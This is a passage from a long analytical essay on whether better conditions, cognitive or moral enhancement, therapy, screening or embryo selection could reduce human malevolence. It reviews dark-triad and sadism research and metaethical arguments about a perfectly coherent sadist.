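Studies that follow the same people find smaller changes. Braig, Gonzalez Avilés and Neyer (2024), in *Codevelopment of the dark triad and depressiveness from emerging adulthood to midlife*, followed 5,127 Germans, aged 22 to 46 at the start, for up to four years. Their statistical model showed declines in Machiavellianism and psychopathy but not in narcissism. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raw average fell from 1.76 to 1.71 for Machiavellianism and from 1.76 to 1.73 for psychopathy, both less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The questionnaire had only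 three statements for each of these two traits, and just 29 per cent of the participants took part in all three rounds.

Orth, Krauss and Back combined data on narcissism from 51 samples with 37,247 people. Antagonistic narcissism, which involves running other people down, fell by 0.41 standard deviations between the ages of 8 and 77. That is a real improvement, but it took nearly seventy years, and a very narcissistic boy who changed by that much would still be fairly narcissistic in old age.

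The effect of abundance on malevolence may depend on why people mellow. Braig and colleagues describe a theory that taking on a job or a family makes people more responsible. If so, people might mellow less in a society where nobody needed to work, unless they took on other duties. Braig and colleagues also found that people whose dark traits declined tended to become less depressed. Better lives may have made them both happier and kinder, in which case abundance could help. It is equally possible that they quarrelled less once they stopped manipulating people, and felt better as a result.

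### Why heritability does not settle the question

Heritability is the fraction of the differences between people in a trait that comes from genes, so it can rise because environments have become more equal. Suppose that genes and environment each contribute 0.5 to the variance of some dark trait, a measure of how much people differ in it. Heritability is then 0.5 ÷ 1.0, or 50 per cent. If a government closes its worst institutions and supports its poorest families, and this halves the environmental part to 0.25, heritability rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 67 per cent. Everyone may have become kinder, and those who grew up in the worst conditions much kinder, but a researcher who looked only at heritability might wrongly infer that improving conditions was pointless.

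A trait can also be strongly genetic and easy to change. In phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, the body cannot break down one component of protein, which builds up and damages the brain if untreated. A special diet from birth prevents most of the harm. Malevolence may have no comparable treatment, but its heritability is not evidence of that.

Personality differences that are not genetic would not necessarily respond to better conditions. Althaus and Baumann attribute roughly 30 to 50 per cent of adult personality differences to genes, 5 to 25 per cent to the shared environment, and 35 to 55 per cent to everything else. They note that this last part includes chance events, new mutations and measurement error, which a government can do little about. So even if half of the differences in sadism are not genetic, abundance could not necessarily remove half of all sadism.

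The small share for family environment depends on the range of homes in the study, so it is less discouraging than it looks. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that severe abuse can transform a child, but it adds little to the total variance because most children do not suffer it. A twin study of ordinary families is therefore little guide to the effect of moving a child from an orphanage to a foster home, which made boys less callous in the Bucharest trial.

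An influence that explains little of the variance in a trait can still shift the average if the influence changes enough. Suppose family environment accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in malevolence, and the relation is causal and linear. Improving a child's home by one standard deviation would then lower the child's score by √0.05, or about 0.22, standard deviations. If the average home became as good as the best 2 per cent are today, an improvement of about two standard deviations, the average score would fall by about 0.45 standard deviations. A twin study that found a 5 per cent share would not rule out a fall of this size, though whether abundance could improve homes that much is a separate question.

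### Could a few exploiters always persist?

In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey gave an evolutionary reason to expect some malevolence to last. She argued that exploiting others works best when few people do it. A swindler in a village of honest people finds plenty of trusting victims, but if swindlers become common, people grow wary and swindlers mostly meet one another. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of a type depends on how common it is.

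The process could keep a small group of exploiters in existence. Suppose, for example, that honest people have a reproductive success of 10 units, while a cheat gets 12 minus 1 for each percentage point of the population that cheats. When 1 per cent are cheats, each gets 11 and leaves more descendants than an honest person, so cheating spreads. At 3 per cent, each gets 9 and cheating declines. The population settles at 2 per cent, and if someone removed half the cheats, the rest would do better and their numbers would recover.

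Mealey distinguished people with a strong inherited disposition to exploit others, whom she expected to be a small and similar share of every population, from people who turn to exploitation because they are losing out in ordinary competition. On her account, abundance should greatly reduce the second group but leave the first mostly unchanged.

One objection is that the mathematics does not require a special type of person. The population in the example is also in balance if everybody cheats 2 per cent of the time, or only when the chance of getting caught is low. Either way, changing the opportunities would change people's behaviour at once. Twin studies make it unlikely that everyone has the same inclinations, but they do not show that exploiters are a distinct group. If thousands of genes each have a small effect, callousness should vary smoothly from person to person, as height does,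 and any cutoff for who counts as an exploiter would be arbitrary.

Harmful traits can also survive without ever bringing an advantage, as many inherited diseases do. New mutations appear in every generation, and selection takes time to remove them, particularly when each one does little damage. The fact that psychopathy and sadism evolved is therefore only weak evidence for Althaus and Baumann's suggestion that these traits must have brought some advantage, at least in certain contexts. To support Mealey, researchers would need evidence that psychopaths have had as many surviving children as other people, despite a greater risk of prison and violent death, and that their reproductive success fell as psychopaths became more common.

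Her argument also explains theft and deceit better than cruelty. A swindler gains money, but a sadist who works to hurt a stranger may gain only enjoyment. Harming a rival can be an advantage in a small contest, and cruelty may help someone intimidate others, but each of these benefits would need separate evidence.

Even if Mealey is right about the past, the balance depends on how much cheats gain from exploitation. If reliable public records cut a cheat's starting return from 12 to 11, the balance in the example falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. But selection would take many generations to produce that change, and only if the lower return led cheats to have fewer children. For a forecast of the next hundred years, the theory is mainly a reason not to expect inherited dispositions to disappear by themselves.

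### How many extreme people would remain?

In the earlier bell-curve example, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in the average roughly halved the number of people with extreme scores. This result depends on scores following a normal distribution and, importantly, keeping the same spread. The table gives numbers for a population of eight billion, and its last column shows what happens if the spread grows.

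| Standard deviations above the old average | Number today | Average falls by 0.2, same spread | Average falls by 0.2, spread 10% wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 182 million | 111 million | 182 million |
| More than 3 | 10.8 million | 5.5 million | 14.5 million |
| More than 4 | 253,000 | 107,000 | 538,000 |

If the average person becomes kinder and the spread of malevolence stays the same, the most extreme group shrinks by the largest proportion. But if the spread also grows by a tenth, the number of people above the 4-standard-deviation mark more than doubles, despite the kinder average. The spread could grow if better conditions mainly helped people who were already only mildly selfish.

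The number of extreme cases could also fall. In the heritability example, equalising the environment cut the variance from 1.0 to 0.75, which reduces the standard deviation by about 13 per cent. Even if the average stayed the same, the number of people above the original 3-standard-deviation mark would fall from 10.8 million to about 2.1 million. That is a drop of about four-fifths, even though heritability would rise to 67 per cent.

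Questionnaire scores do not follow a bell curve. In the German study by Braig and colleagues, the average for Machiavellianism was 1.76 and the standard deviation was 0.76, so the lowest possible score of 1 was one standard deviation below the average. A bell curve would put about 16 per cent of people below that minimum. The underlying trait might still follow a bell curve if the questionnaire is too crude to separate kind people from very kind ones. But the high end is hard to check, because a bell curve would put only about seven of the study's 5,127 participants more than three standard deviations above the average.

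The biggest risk is that the cruellest people are a separate group, like Mealey's inherited exploiters, who would not respond to conditions that improve everyone else. If half of the 10.8 million belonged to such a group, a fall of 0.2 for everybody else would leave just over 8 million extreme people instead of 5.5 million. The twin studies give a little evidence against this. Heritability was 67 per cent among seven-year-olds with extreme callousness, close to the 76.5 per cent that Takahashi and colleagues found across the whole range of children. Similar figures would be expected if very callous children were at the far end of the ordinary range. But teachers rated the first group and mothers the second, and a separate group with the same heritability would also produce this match.

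## Would cognitive or moral enhancement make cruel people kinder?

If some people would still want to hurt others even in good conditions, a society might try to change them directly. It could make them more intelligent, in the hope that they would decide against cruelty, or it could change what they feel and want. There is more evidence about intelligence, because psychologists have measured it alongside dark traits for decades.

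### Are malevolent people unusually clever?

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples, with 10,313 people in total, and found average correlations of −0.05 to 0.03 between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. These results support neither of the two ideas it tested: that very bright people might exploit others more because they find it easier to manipulate them and get away with it, or that less able people might do so more because they can't succeed through ability.

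O'Boyle's team left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so they could have missed a link among more dangerous people. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) included such groups and drew on 143 studies. Psychopathy correlated at about −0.08 with intelligence, while narcissism and Machiavellianism showed no clear relation to it. More intelligent people scored slightly lower on the impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side of psychopathy, but they were just as likely as anyone else to be grandiose and to manipulate people with superficial charm.

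One of Michels's results suggests a stronger link. Seven research teams supplied their original data, on 966 people. The correlation was −0.32 in the pooled data but about −0.1 in most of the separate data sets. Each sample may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relation, but pooling can also create a correlation. If one sample consists of prisoners with high psychopathy and low test scores, and another of people with neither, the combined data will show a link even if there is none within either group.

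Neither meta-analysis covered sadism. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, reports a correlation of −0.24 between sadism and IQ among 701 people, but the result has not been peer-reviewed. Careless answers could explain much of this correlation. Suppose attentive people average 1.6 on a five-point sadism scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and their sadism is unrelated to their intelligence. If 5 per cent of participants click at random, so that they average 3 for sadism and score 30 points lower on the IQ test, the overall correlation will be about −0.18.

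### What more intelligence would change

Even if the link between intelligence and psychopathy were entirely causal, it would be too weak to help much. At Michels's more exact correlation of −0.075, raising everyone's IQ by 30 points would lower psychopathy by only 0.15 standard deviations.

We also cannot assume that very intelligent people are safe. The most intelligent 1 per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people. If malevolence follows a bell curve and is unrelated to intelligence, about 108,000 of them are more than three standard deviations above average in malevolence. A correlation of −0.075 between intelligence and malevolence would roughly halve that number.

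People who score low on intelligence tests are more likely to have criminal convictions, but this doesn't show that intelligence makes people less cruel, because convictions depend on who gets caught. Suppose 1,000 clever men and 1,000 less clever men are equally cruel, and 100 in each group assault someone. If the police catch 20 of the clever attackers and 50 of the others, the less clever group will look two and a half times as violent.

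Intelligence can also keep someone out of crime without changing what he wants. A clever man may have a well-paid job to lose, and may realise that his neighbour's cameras would record him. This also affects research on psychopathy. The most widely used checklist counts past crimes, so a man whose intelligence has kept him out of court scores lower than an equally callous man with a long record.

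### Pinker's argument from abstract reasoning

Greater intelligence might still reduce cruelty across a whole society by changing what people think is acceptable. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, with especially large gains in abstract reasoning. Pinker thinks people who are used to abstract reasoning find it easier to step outside their own point of view. A man who objects to being beaten for his religion can see that a neighbour of another religion could object for the same reason. On this account, better reasoning helped people extend moral concern to other races, to children and to animals.

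The fall in violence only partly matches the rise in test scores. In the United States and much of western Europe, homicide rose steeply between the 1960s and about 1990, while test scores were also rising. Europe's largest fall in homicide came centuries before intelligence tests existed. Germany in the 1930s had some of the best universities in the world, and many educated Germans used their abilities to plan and justify mass murder. Policing, trade and government changed over the same centuries, so it is hard to tell how much reasoning contributed to the decline in violence.

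Even if Pinker is right about ordinary people, his argument may not apply to sadists. Consistency gives someone a reason to extend the concern he already has, say from his own children to a stranger's. It gives less of a reason to a man who cares about nobody, since he can admit that his victim objects to pain exactly as he would, and enjoy it for that reason. (Whether perfect reasoning would nonetheless require him to give up cruelty is a question for philosophy.)

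Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, repeat Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century killed 100 million people, and that two billion would have died at the death rate of a typical tribal society. But they think more powerful weapons offset this progress, because one outbreak of violence could now kill everybody.

### Would cleverer people be more dangerous?

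The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Science puts the means of mass killing into more hands, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science. Among billions of people, a few are bound to want to use those means. Persson and Savulescu concluded that faster science is in one respect a change for the worse until people also become morally better, which they did not expect to happen soon.

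In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) rejects the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. He points to a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board, in no more time than the Virginia Tech gunman took to kill 32 people in 2007. Persson and Savulescu reply that the passenger could save so many people only because someone else had put them in danger. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but very few will ever have the chance to save a crowd. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card.

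The reply is convincing about what one person can do, but the overall danger also depends on how many people are trying to cause harm and how many are trying to prevent it. Far more people work on vaccines and aircraft safety than on mass murder, so if cognitive enhancement helped everyone equally, the defenders would gain far more brainpower in total. That would be enough if defences kept up with attacks, but not if a single successful attack were irreversible.

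Harris also objects that delaying cognitive enhancement would cost lives, since better science could prevent deaths from disease and other natural causes. He adds that incompetence could cause a catastrophe, and moral enhancement would not cure incompetence. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting a delay and say faster science may be necessary to find a means of moral enhancement in time. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise warn that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten moral enhancement. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to make people cleverer than about whether doing so would make them better.

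### Correcting beliefs or changing feelings

Harris thinks reasoning and education are the only proven means of moral enhancement. His main example is racism, which he believes rests largely on false beliefs and careless generalisation. Education, public disapproval and the law have greatly reduced it, and he expects better thinking to reduce it further.

Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but point out that people often know what is right and fail to do it. They suspect that much apparent tolerance hides a dislike of outsiders that can resurface when resources run short, citing the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also note that hormone treatment can reduce the sex drive of male sex offenders who are attracted to children, and so their risk of offending, more effectively than any improvement in their reasoning.

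In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Douglas defends a more limited proposal. He counts a change as moral enhancement if it can reasonably be expected to leave someone with better motives overall than they would otherwise have had. Because people disagree about which motives are best, he starts with emotions that interfere with almost any good motive, such as the impulse to attack someone after a mild provocation. Weakening that impulse would help a person reason and feel sympathy.

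Harris doubts that anyone could change such emotions reliably without correcting the beliefs behind them. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, answers that therapists already do something similar for people who fear spiders. They expose the patient to increasingly spider-like things until the fear fades, even if he still believes spiders are poisonous. Painkillers also relieve pain without removing its cause.

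Harris's approach suits cruelty that rests on false beliefs. If a man beats his daughter because he thinks it will improve her character, he may stop if he sees evidence that it won't. But a sadist may have no false belief to correct, since he knows that his victim is suffering and that he enjoys it. Douglas's approach looks more promising for him, although weakening the wrong emotion could backfire. For example, a treatment that reduced his sudden anger but not his enjoyment of others' pain might make him more patient and less reckless in his cruelty.

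Harris also worries that a drug would weaken emotions people need. Someone who felt no strong aversion to a man who had tortured her brother would be worse for it. This is a serious problem for drugs that reduce anger or hostility in general. It seems less serious for a treatment aimed only at enjoyment of an innocent person's pain, because it is hard to think of anything valuable that depends on that enjoyment. But nobody has such a treatment, and the brain may not separate this pleasure neatly from the enjoyment of winning or of a cruel joke.

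Harris also defends the freedom to do wrong because he thinks there can be no virtue without it. Persson and Savulescu reply that a decent person who could never bring herself to commit murder is no less free than someone who is tempted to.

This reply doesn't cover methods that only block actions. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which would predict people's decisions and prevent them from carrying out atrocities. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone under this kind of control could keep all his immoral motives, so such control might not count as moral enhancement on Douglas's definition. A sadist would be harmless as long as the machine worked. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that people would be unfree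 even if the machine never intervened, because they would live under the power of whoever controlled it. He also thinks people are much more likely to misuse any technology that reshapes behaviour than to use it for good. A sadist who gained control of the God Machine could use it to stop his victims from resisting him.

### Group therapy for psychopaths in Ontario

A maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, ran a therapeutic community for more than a decade, in which mentally disordered offenders lived together and treated one another through intensive group work. In *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (1992), Rice, Grant Harris and Cormier followed 176 men who had spent at least two years there. They compared these men with untreated offenders, most of whom had gone to prison, matched for age, criminal record and the offence that had led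 to their detention.

Non-psychopathic men who went through the programme reoffended less than those who were untreated, but psychopaths who went through it committed more violent offences after release than untreated psychopaths.

A popular explanation is that the therapy taught psychopaths to read other people's feelings, and that they used this skill against those people. If so, improving callous people's social understanding could be harmful, even though the same improvement helps other people. But the researchers used old records and did not assign men to treatment at random, so matching may have missed some differences between the groups. The programme was also a poor example of therapy, because patients were forced to take part and ran much of it themselves with little supervision. The result is a good reason not to repeat the programme, but it doesn't show that psychopaths are untreatable.

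### Better results with teenagers

The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin treats some of the most violent boys in the state's custody. According to Psychotherapy Networker's *Sympathy For The Devil*, the 29-bed center is unusual because clinicians run it instead of wardens. *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features* (Caldwell and colleagues, 2006) reports on 141 boys with high psychopathy scores, of whom 56 received the Mendota programme and 85 received the usual treatment in ordinary juvenile institutions. Over the two years after release, the boys who received the usual treatment were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence as the Mendota boys.

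This was not a randomised trial either. Officials used Mendota as a last resort, which should have made its results look worse, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The reduction in serious reoffending remained after the researchers adjusted for how boys came to be in each group. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that reviews crime programmes, also describes a 2005 study in which Caldwell and Gregory Van Rybroek compared 147 other youths with 101 whom Mendota had treated until staff recommended their release. That comparison may overstate the programme's benefit, because staff might never have recommended release for boys who made no progress.

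CrimeSolutions notes that the 2006 study found no significant difference in overall reoffending. If the programme reduced violence but not crime in general, the boys may have become less willing to hurt people but still willing to steal. Or they may have learned only that violence brings longer sentences. To tell which, researchers would have to measure whether the boys cared more about their victims, using a test that a boy hoping for early release couldn't fake.

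Less intensive treatment may help people whose dark traits are milder. The psychologist Nathan Hudson reported that personality exercises meant to make people more agreeable also lowered their scores for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. This suggests that practising kind behaviour can change how people see themselves, even if nobody treats the dark traits directly. But people who have just spent weeks trying to be nicer may describe themselves as nicer without having changed much. Hudson also did not study violent offenders, and the callous boys at Mendota needed far more than exercises.

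### Drugs that make people reluctant to harm

In 2010, Molly Crockett and her colleagues reported that a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effects of serotonin, made healthy volunteers more likely to condemn harming one person directly to save several others. The drug also made them less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses.

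Rejecting an offer can be spiteful, although the motive may be to punish unfairness. In a later experiment, volunteers who had taken citalopram gave up more money to spare a stranger from electric shocks than those who had taken a placebo, and also gave up more to spare themselves.

These results show that drugs can shift decisions about harm, but they offer less hope of making cruel people kinder. In the 2010 experiment, citalopram had a stronger effect on people who already had a lot of empathy. If that pattern holds generally, the drug would have less effect on the people who most need it. Many millions of people already take citalopram or similar drugs for depression, and nobody has shown that this cures sadism, although few doctors have prescribed the drugs for that purpose.

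Whether the volunteers became more moral is also debatable. Ethical theories disagree about whether it is right to refuse to harm one person to save five. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* describes this disagreement about what moral thinking involves as an obstacle to moral enhancement in general. It would matter less for sadism, since almost every theory condemns torturing people for fun. Other methods also seem to have narrow effects. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that brain stimulation is more likely to change some moral decisions than to improve a person in general.

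### Would cruel people agree to change?

A treatment can help only if people take it. Douglas cites a survey about nineteen traits that technology might one day improve. People were least willing to enhance their empathy and kindness. The psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin reported in 2020 that people were less interested in becoming more honest, fair or compassionate than in changing traits such as anxiety. The link between having room to improve and wanting to improve was also weaker for moral traits. Neither study focused on people with strong dark traits, but there is little reason to expect them to be keener than average to improve morally.

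Anxious people usually want help because anxiety is unpleasant for them, but callousness mostly hurts other people. Althaus and Baumann point out that malevolent people with good self-control and no other mental illness have no reason to see a therapist, and courts seldom get the chance to order them into treatment.

Some sadists might still accept treatment. A sadist might be glad to lose the urge if his mood is worse after hurting people, as it was for Chester's participants, or if he has lost his family because of it. One who values only his own enjoyment should accept a drug that replaces his pleasure in cruelty with an equally strong pleasure in music. But a man who wants his enemies to suffer, whether or not he enjoys it, should refuse, because after taking the drug he would stop making them suffer, which would be a loss by his present standards.

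Voluntary treatment could therefore improve the average person without changing most of the cruellest people. Suppose a treatment lowers malevolence by one standard deviation, and half of all people take it, but only a tenth of those who score more than three standard deviations above average do. The average falls by about half a standard deviation, which is a very large change, but the number of people above that original threshold falls only from 10.8 million to about 9.7 million. If everyone's score had fallen by half a standard deviation, fewer than two million people would remain above it.

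A government could reward people for undergoing treatment or make it compulsory. Rewards would attract people who wanted the money and were willing to fake the results. Compulsion might work better, but the government would need a reliable way to identify malevolent people and enough restraint not to force treatment on its critics.

### Screening people for power

Althaus and Baumann's proposals for screening would keep cruel people out of the positions where they could do the most harm, such as head of government or chief executive, but would not make them kinder. Screening might also apply to the people whose judgements train advanced AI, or to the first people to have their minds copied onto a computer, if that ever becomes possible.

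Clever people can lie in questionnaires and interviews, so Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former colleagues and friends, but a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. They also suggest brain scans that could detect pleasure at seeing someone in pain. Researchers would need known examples to develop such a test, and most of the psychopaths they could study have already been caught. The test might therefore work worst on the careful, successful people it is meant to find.

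Even an excellent test for extreme malevolence would make many mistakes if everyone had to take it. Suppose it identifies 99 per cent of extremely malevolent people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million people, 1,300 of whom are extremely malevolent, it would flag 1,287 of them and 9,987 others, so only about one in nine of the people flagged would be extremely malevolent. If only candidates for high office took the test, and 5 per cent of them were extremely malevolent, that share would rise to about five in six. Testing only a few powerful people would therefore make positive results more reliable, and it would also be less intrusive.

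Althaus and Baumann compare this test to a top-secret security clearance, which involves questions about marriage, finances and medical history that would be unacceptable for an ordinary job. They also recognize that a government could falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths, and that it may be unfair to exclude people who have done nothing wrong for a trait they can't change. Some companies and parties might not want the test, because a ruthless negotiator can be useful to them.

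### Selecting embryos

Genetic selection would happen before birth. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Researchers could give each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Althaus and Baumann do not recommend genetic enhancement in general, but they think that if it happens, it should include selection against malevolence. They suggest avoiding embryos that score above, for example, the 99th percentile for dark traits, which would reduce the number of people with extreme levels of these traits while barely changing the average.

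With present knowledge, selecting embryos against dark traits would achieve very little. If a genetic score accounted for 5 per cent of the differences in a dark trait, only about one in twenty of the people more than three standard deviations above average on that trait would have been in the top 1 per cent for the score. Althaus and Baumann report that between 2 and 8 per cent of newborns in several Western countries come from IVF. If 8 per cent of all parents used IVF and every one of them avoided embryos in the top 1 per cent, the number of people with such extreme traits in the next generation would fall by about 0.4 per cent. If the score accounted for 30 per cent of the differences and every parent avoided those embryos, the number would fall by about a quarter.

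Althaus and Baumann warn that selection strong enough to shift personality by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good, because very trusting people are easy to exploit and a little Machiavellianism can be useful in politics. They worry more that a dictatorship might treat independence and rebellion as "antisocial tendencies" and breed them out. They think public campaigning for selection would be premature, and prefer research into the genetics of dark traits and into ways of preventing misuse.

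Parents might begin selecting for intelligence long before anyone can select reliably against cruelty. Because intelligence and cruelty are almost unrelated, this would leave the share of cruel people about the same but make them more capable. This is a version of Persson and Savulescu's original worry. Althaus and Baumann expect extraordinarily intelligent people to hold a disproportionate share of powerful positions, and they think the risks from sadists and psychopaths among them would outweigh any plausible benefit.

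## Would a sadist who reasoned perfectly give up sadism?

Even the cleverest people psychologists have tested make mistakes, hold false beliefs and have conflicting desires. Perhaps some of them are cruel only because their reasoning is still flawed, and far greater cognitive enhancement would remove their cruelty. No experiment can test this, because nobody reasons perfectly. Philosophers have instead imagined a sadist who does and tried to find something wrong with his reasoning.

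### A sadist with no mistakes to correct

The ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, is an imaginary man who wants above all to make others suffer. He knows every relevant fact, including how his victims feel, makes no errors of logic, and has no wishes that conflict with his cruelty, such as a wish to be loved. Allan Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999) introduced him in a response to lectures by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, and Sharon Street used him ten years later to defend her own theory of reasons.

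Street's theory is a form of constructivism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains, constructivists think that truths about what people have reason to do depend on how people reason and value things, not on independent moral facts. Street also follows David Hume in thinking that reason alone does not require anyone to hold any particular value. Her argument about Caligula runs roughly as follows:

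1. Something is a reason for a person only if his judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgements about reasons.
2. Caligula judges that the suffering of others is a reason to torture them.
3. None of his other judgements conflicts with this one, and no fact he could learn would change it.
4. His judgement therefore survives, so he has a reason to torture people and no reason to stop.

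Many people find this conclusion repugnant. The blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), which summarises an article by Street with the same title, lists four of her replies. Real people are unlikely to be as coherent as Caligula. If we imagined him in full detail, he would probably seem so unlike us that his reasons would surprise us less. Even if he has a reason to torture, nobody else does, so the rest of us can still condemn him, and we would be right to stop him.

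These replies make the theory easier to accept, but they leave a practical problem. If Street is right, society could restrain Caligula but could never show him, on his own terms, that he should change.

### Korsgaard's argument from the value of humanity

In her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard argues that everyone who acts for reasons is committed to morality. People can step back from an urge and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a principle, and the one they choose expresses what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself". For example, a woman may value herself as a doctor and feel she could not live with herself if she betrayed a patient.

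Caligula can accept all of this. He could value himself as a tormentor and feel ashamed of having let a victim go. Korsgaard acknowledges that this part of her argument doesn't establish morality, because a person's principle could cover only their own interests, or even just the desire of the moment. It becomes a moral principle only if it covers every rational being.

Korsgaard's final step is meant to close this gap. Torture matters to Caligula because he has reflected on it and chosen it as a goal. If choosing a goal can make it worth pursuing, he must think that his capacity to reflect and choose, which Korsgaard calls humanity, is itself valuable. His victims have the same capacity, so he must value it in them too or be inconsistent. Korsgaard thinks a member of the Mafia is inconsistent in this way, because he can't justify his conduct by principles that apply to everyone.

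Critics reply that something can make other things valuable without being valuable itself. Escaping from prison is valuable only because there is a prison, but that doesn't make the prison valuable. And even if Caligula must value his own humanity, it may not follow that he must value other people's. A man can value his own reputation and still want a rival's ruined, and Caligula might value his own power to choose simply because it is his.

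The philosopher Onora O'Neill offers a Kantian argument that does not depend on this step. She thinks reasoning has to follow principles that other people could share, and that people could not all live by a principle of destroying one another's ability to act. Caligula might agree that it would be a disaster if everyone tortured. But he wants only to do it himself, so O'Neill would still have to persuade him that he must act on principles others could adopt.

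Korsgaard's other defence is that some principles are part of what it means to act at all, much as giving shelter is part of what it means to be a house. Caligula would then fail both as a decent person and as an agent. David Enoch has objected that someone could be indifferent to this failure. If Caligula learned that his behaviour did not count as real agency, he could keep behaving the same way, and his victims would suffer just as much.

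Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument might not change a real sadist. She distinguishes the authority of reflection from its power, and accepts that people often ignore what they have concluded they should do, then punish themselves with guilt and remorse. But callous people feel little guilt, so a callous sadist could agree with the argument, ignore it and feel almost no remorse.

### Smith's claim that rational people would agree

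Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person, in his sense, has no false beliefs, knows all the relevant facts, and has desires that are as coherent and unified as possible. Smith also thought that all fully rational people would come to want the same things done in the same circumstances. People who argue about whether there is a reason to keep a promise think they are disagreeing about a single question rather than reporting their own tastes. If Smith is right, someone as cruel as Caligula has not reflected enough to be fully rational.

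Smith's view has an advantage over Korsgaard's on motivation, since on it a fully rational Caligula would *want* to stop. But it is hard to show that rational people would agree.

Consistency alone is not enough to produce agreement. Suppose a man believes that anyone may torture a stranger for fun, that nobody may torture his daughter for fun, and that the same rules apply to every innocent person. These beliefs conflict, because his daughter is a stranger to most people. He could remove the conflict by deciding that nobody may torture strangers, that strangers may torture his daughter, or that his family is a special case. Logic requires him to give up at least one of his beliefs, but not any particular one.

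Smith could answer that the best set of desires is the most unified one, and that kindness fits better with the rest of what people want. This may be true of most people, but Caligula's desires are about as unified as desires can be, because everything else he wants serves one ruling aim.

Other philosophers think Caligula's cruelty can be a failure even if he is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Lenman sees figures like Caligula as a sign of political collapse, because he thinks people should work out how to live by deliberating together over time. Dale Dorsey thinks such a person undermines himself as a social being. Both accounts could give an ordinary sadist a motive to change, since he needs friends, customers and neighbours. But great wealth and capable machines could weaken that motive by making him much less dependent on other people.

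Street later looked for a reason that everyone would share. We all become attached to people and things we will lose. Drawing on Buddhism, she suggests that we can cope by identifying with awareness itself, which nobody owns and which cannot be lost in the same way, and that doing so leads to compassion. Caligula has a version of this problem too, since his own death will put his victims out of reach. He might therefore adopt this outlook for his own sake. But he could also prefer a life of cruelty that ends in grief, and it is hard to see how Street could show that this would be a mistake.

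### The fact that realists think he misses

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. They can accept that Caligula is perfectly coherent and still say he is mistaken, just as someone's beliefs about a flat earth could be consistent but false. On this view, he knows every fact about his victims except that torturing them is wrong.

Realists often use an example from Derek Parfit to argue that a desire can be mistaken in itself. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he knows he will hate the agony when it comes. He has no false beliefs, but his preference seems irrational. The forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses this example to question whether any level of intelligence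 can be combined with any final goal.

Street thinks the man could be coherent, depending on how we fill in the details. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one possibility, in which his preferences change at midnight, so his earlier self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer. The post favours a different reading because such changes complicate the case. If his preferences do change at midnight, he resembles a tormentor and a victim who share one body, so he is no easier to judge than Caligula.

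Even if the man's preference is irrational, Caligula's may not be. The man brings agony on himself because of a day of the week, while Caligula hurts only people he doesn't care about. A realist can say that ignoring pain because it is someone else's is just as arbitrary as ignoring it because it falls on a Tuesday. But this would make complete selfishness irrational too, and many people doubt that it is.

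Street's best-known objection to realism is that evolution shaped our values by favoring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched moral truths that had nothing to do with reproduction. If she is right, realists can't easily explain how they know they see the moral facts and Caligula doesn't.

Moral realists disagree about whether learning that torture is wrong would change Caligula. Some think that anyone who really believes an act is wrong must feel some motivation to avoid it. They would have to explain how Caligula could come to believe this about torture, since he already knows everything about his victims' pain and likes it. Others think that a person can know an act is wrong and not care, so Caligula could learn the moral truth and carry on. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts that realism may be true but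 argues that the underlying difficulty is about action rather than truth, since Caligula could admit that torture is wrong and still wonder why that should stop him.

### Regretting cruelty and approving of it

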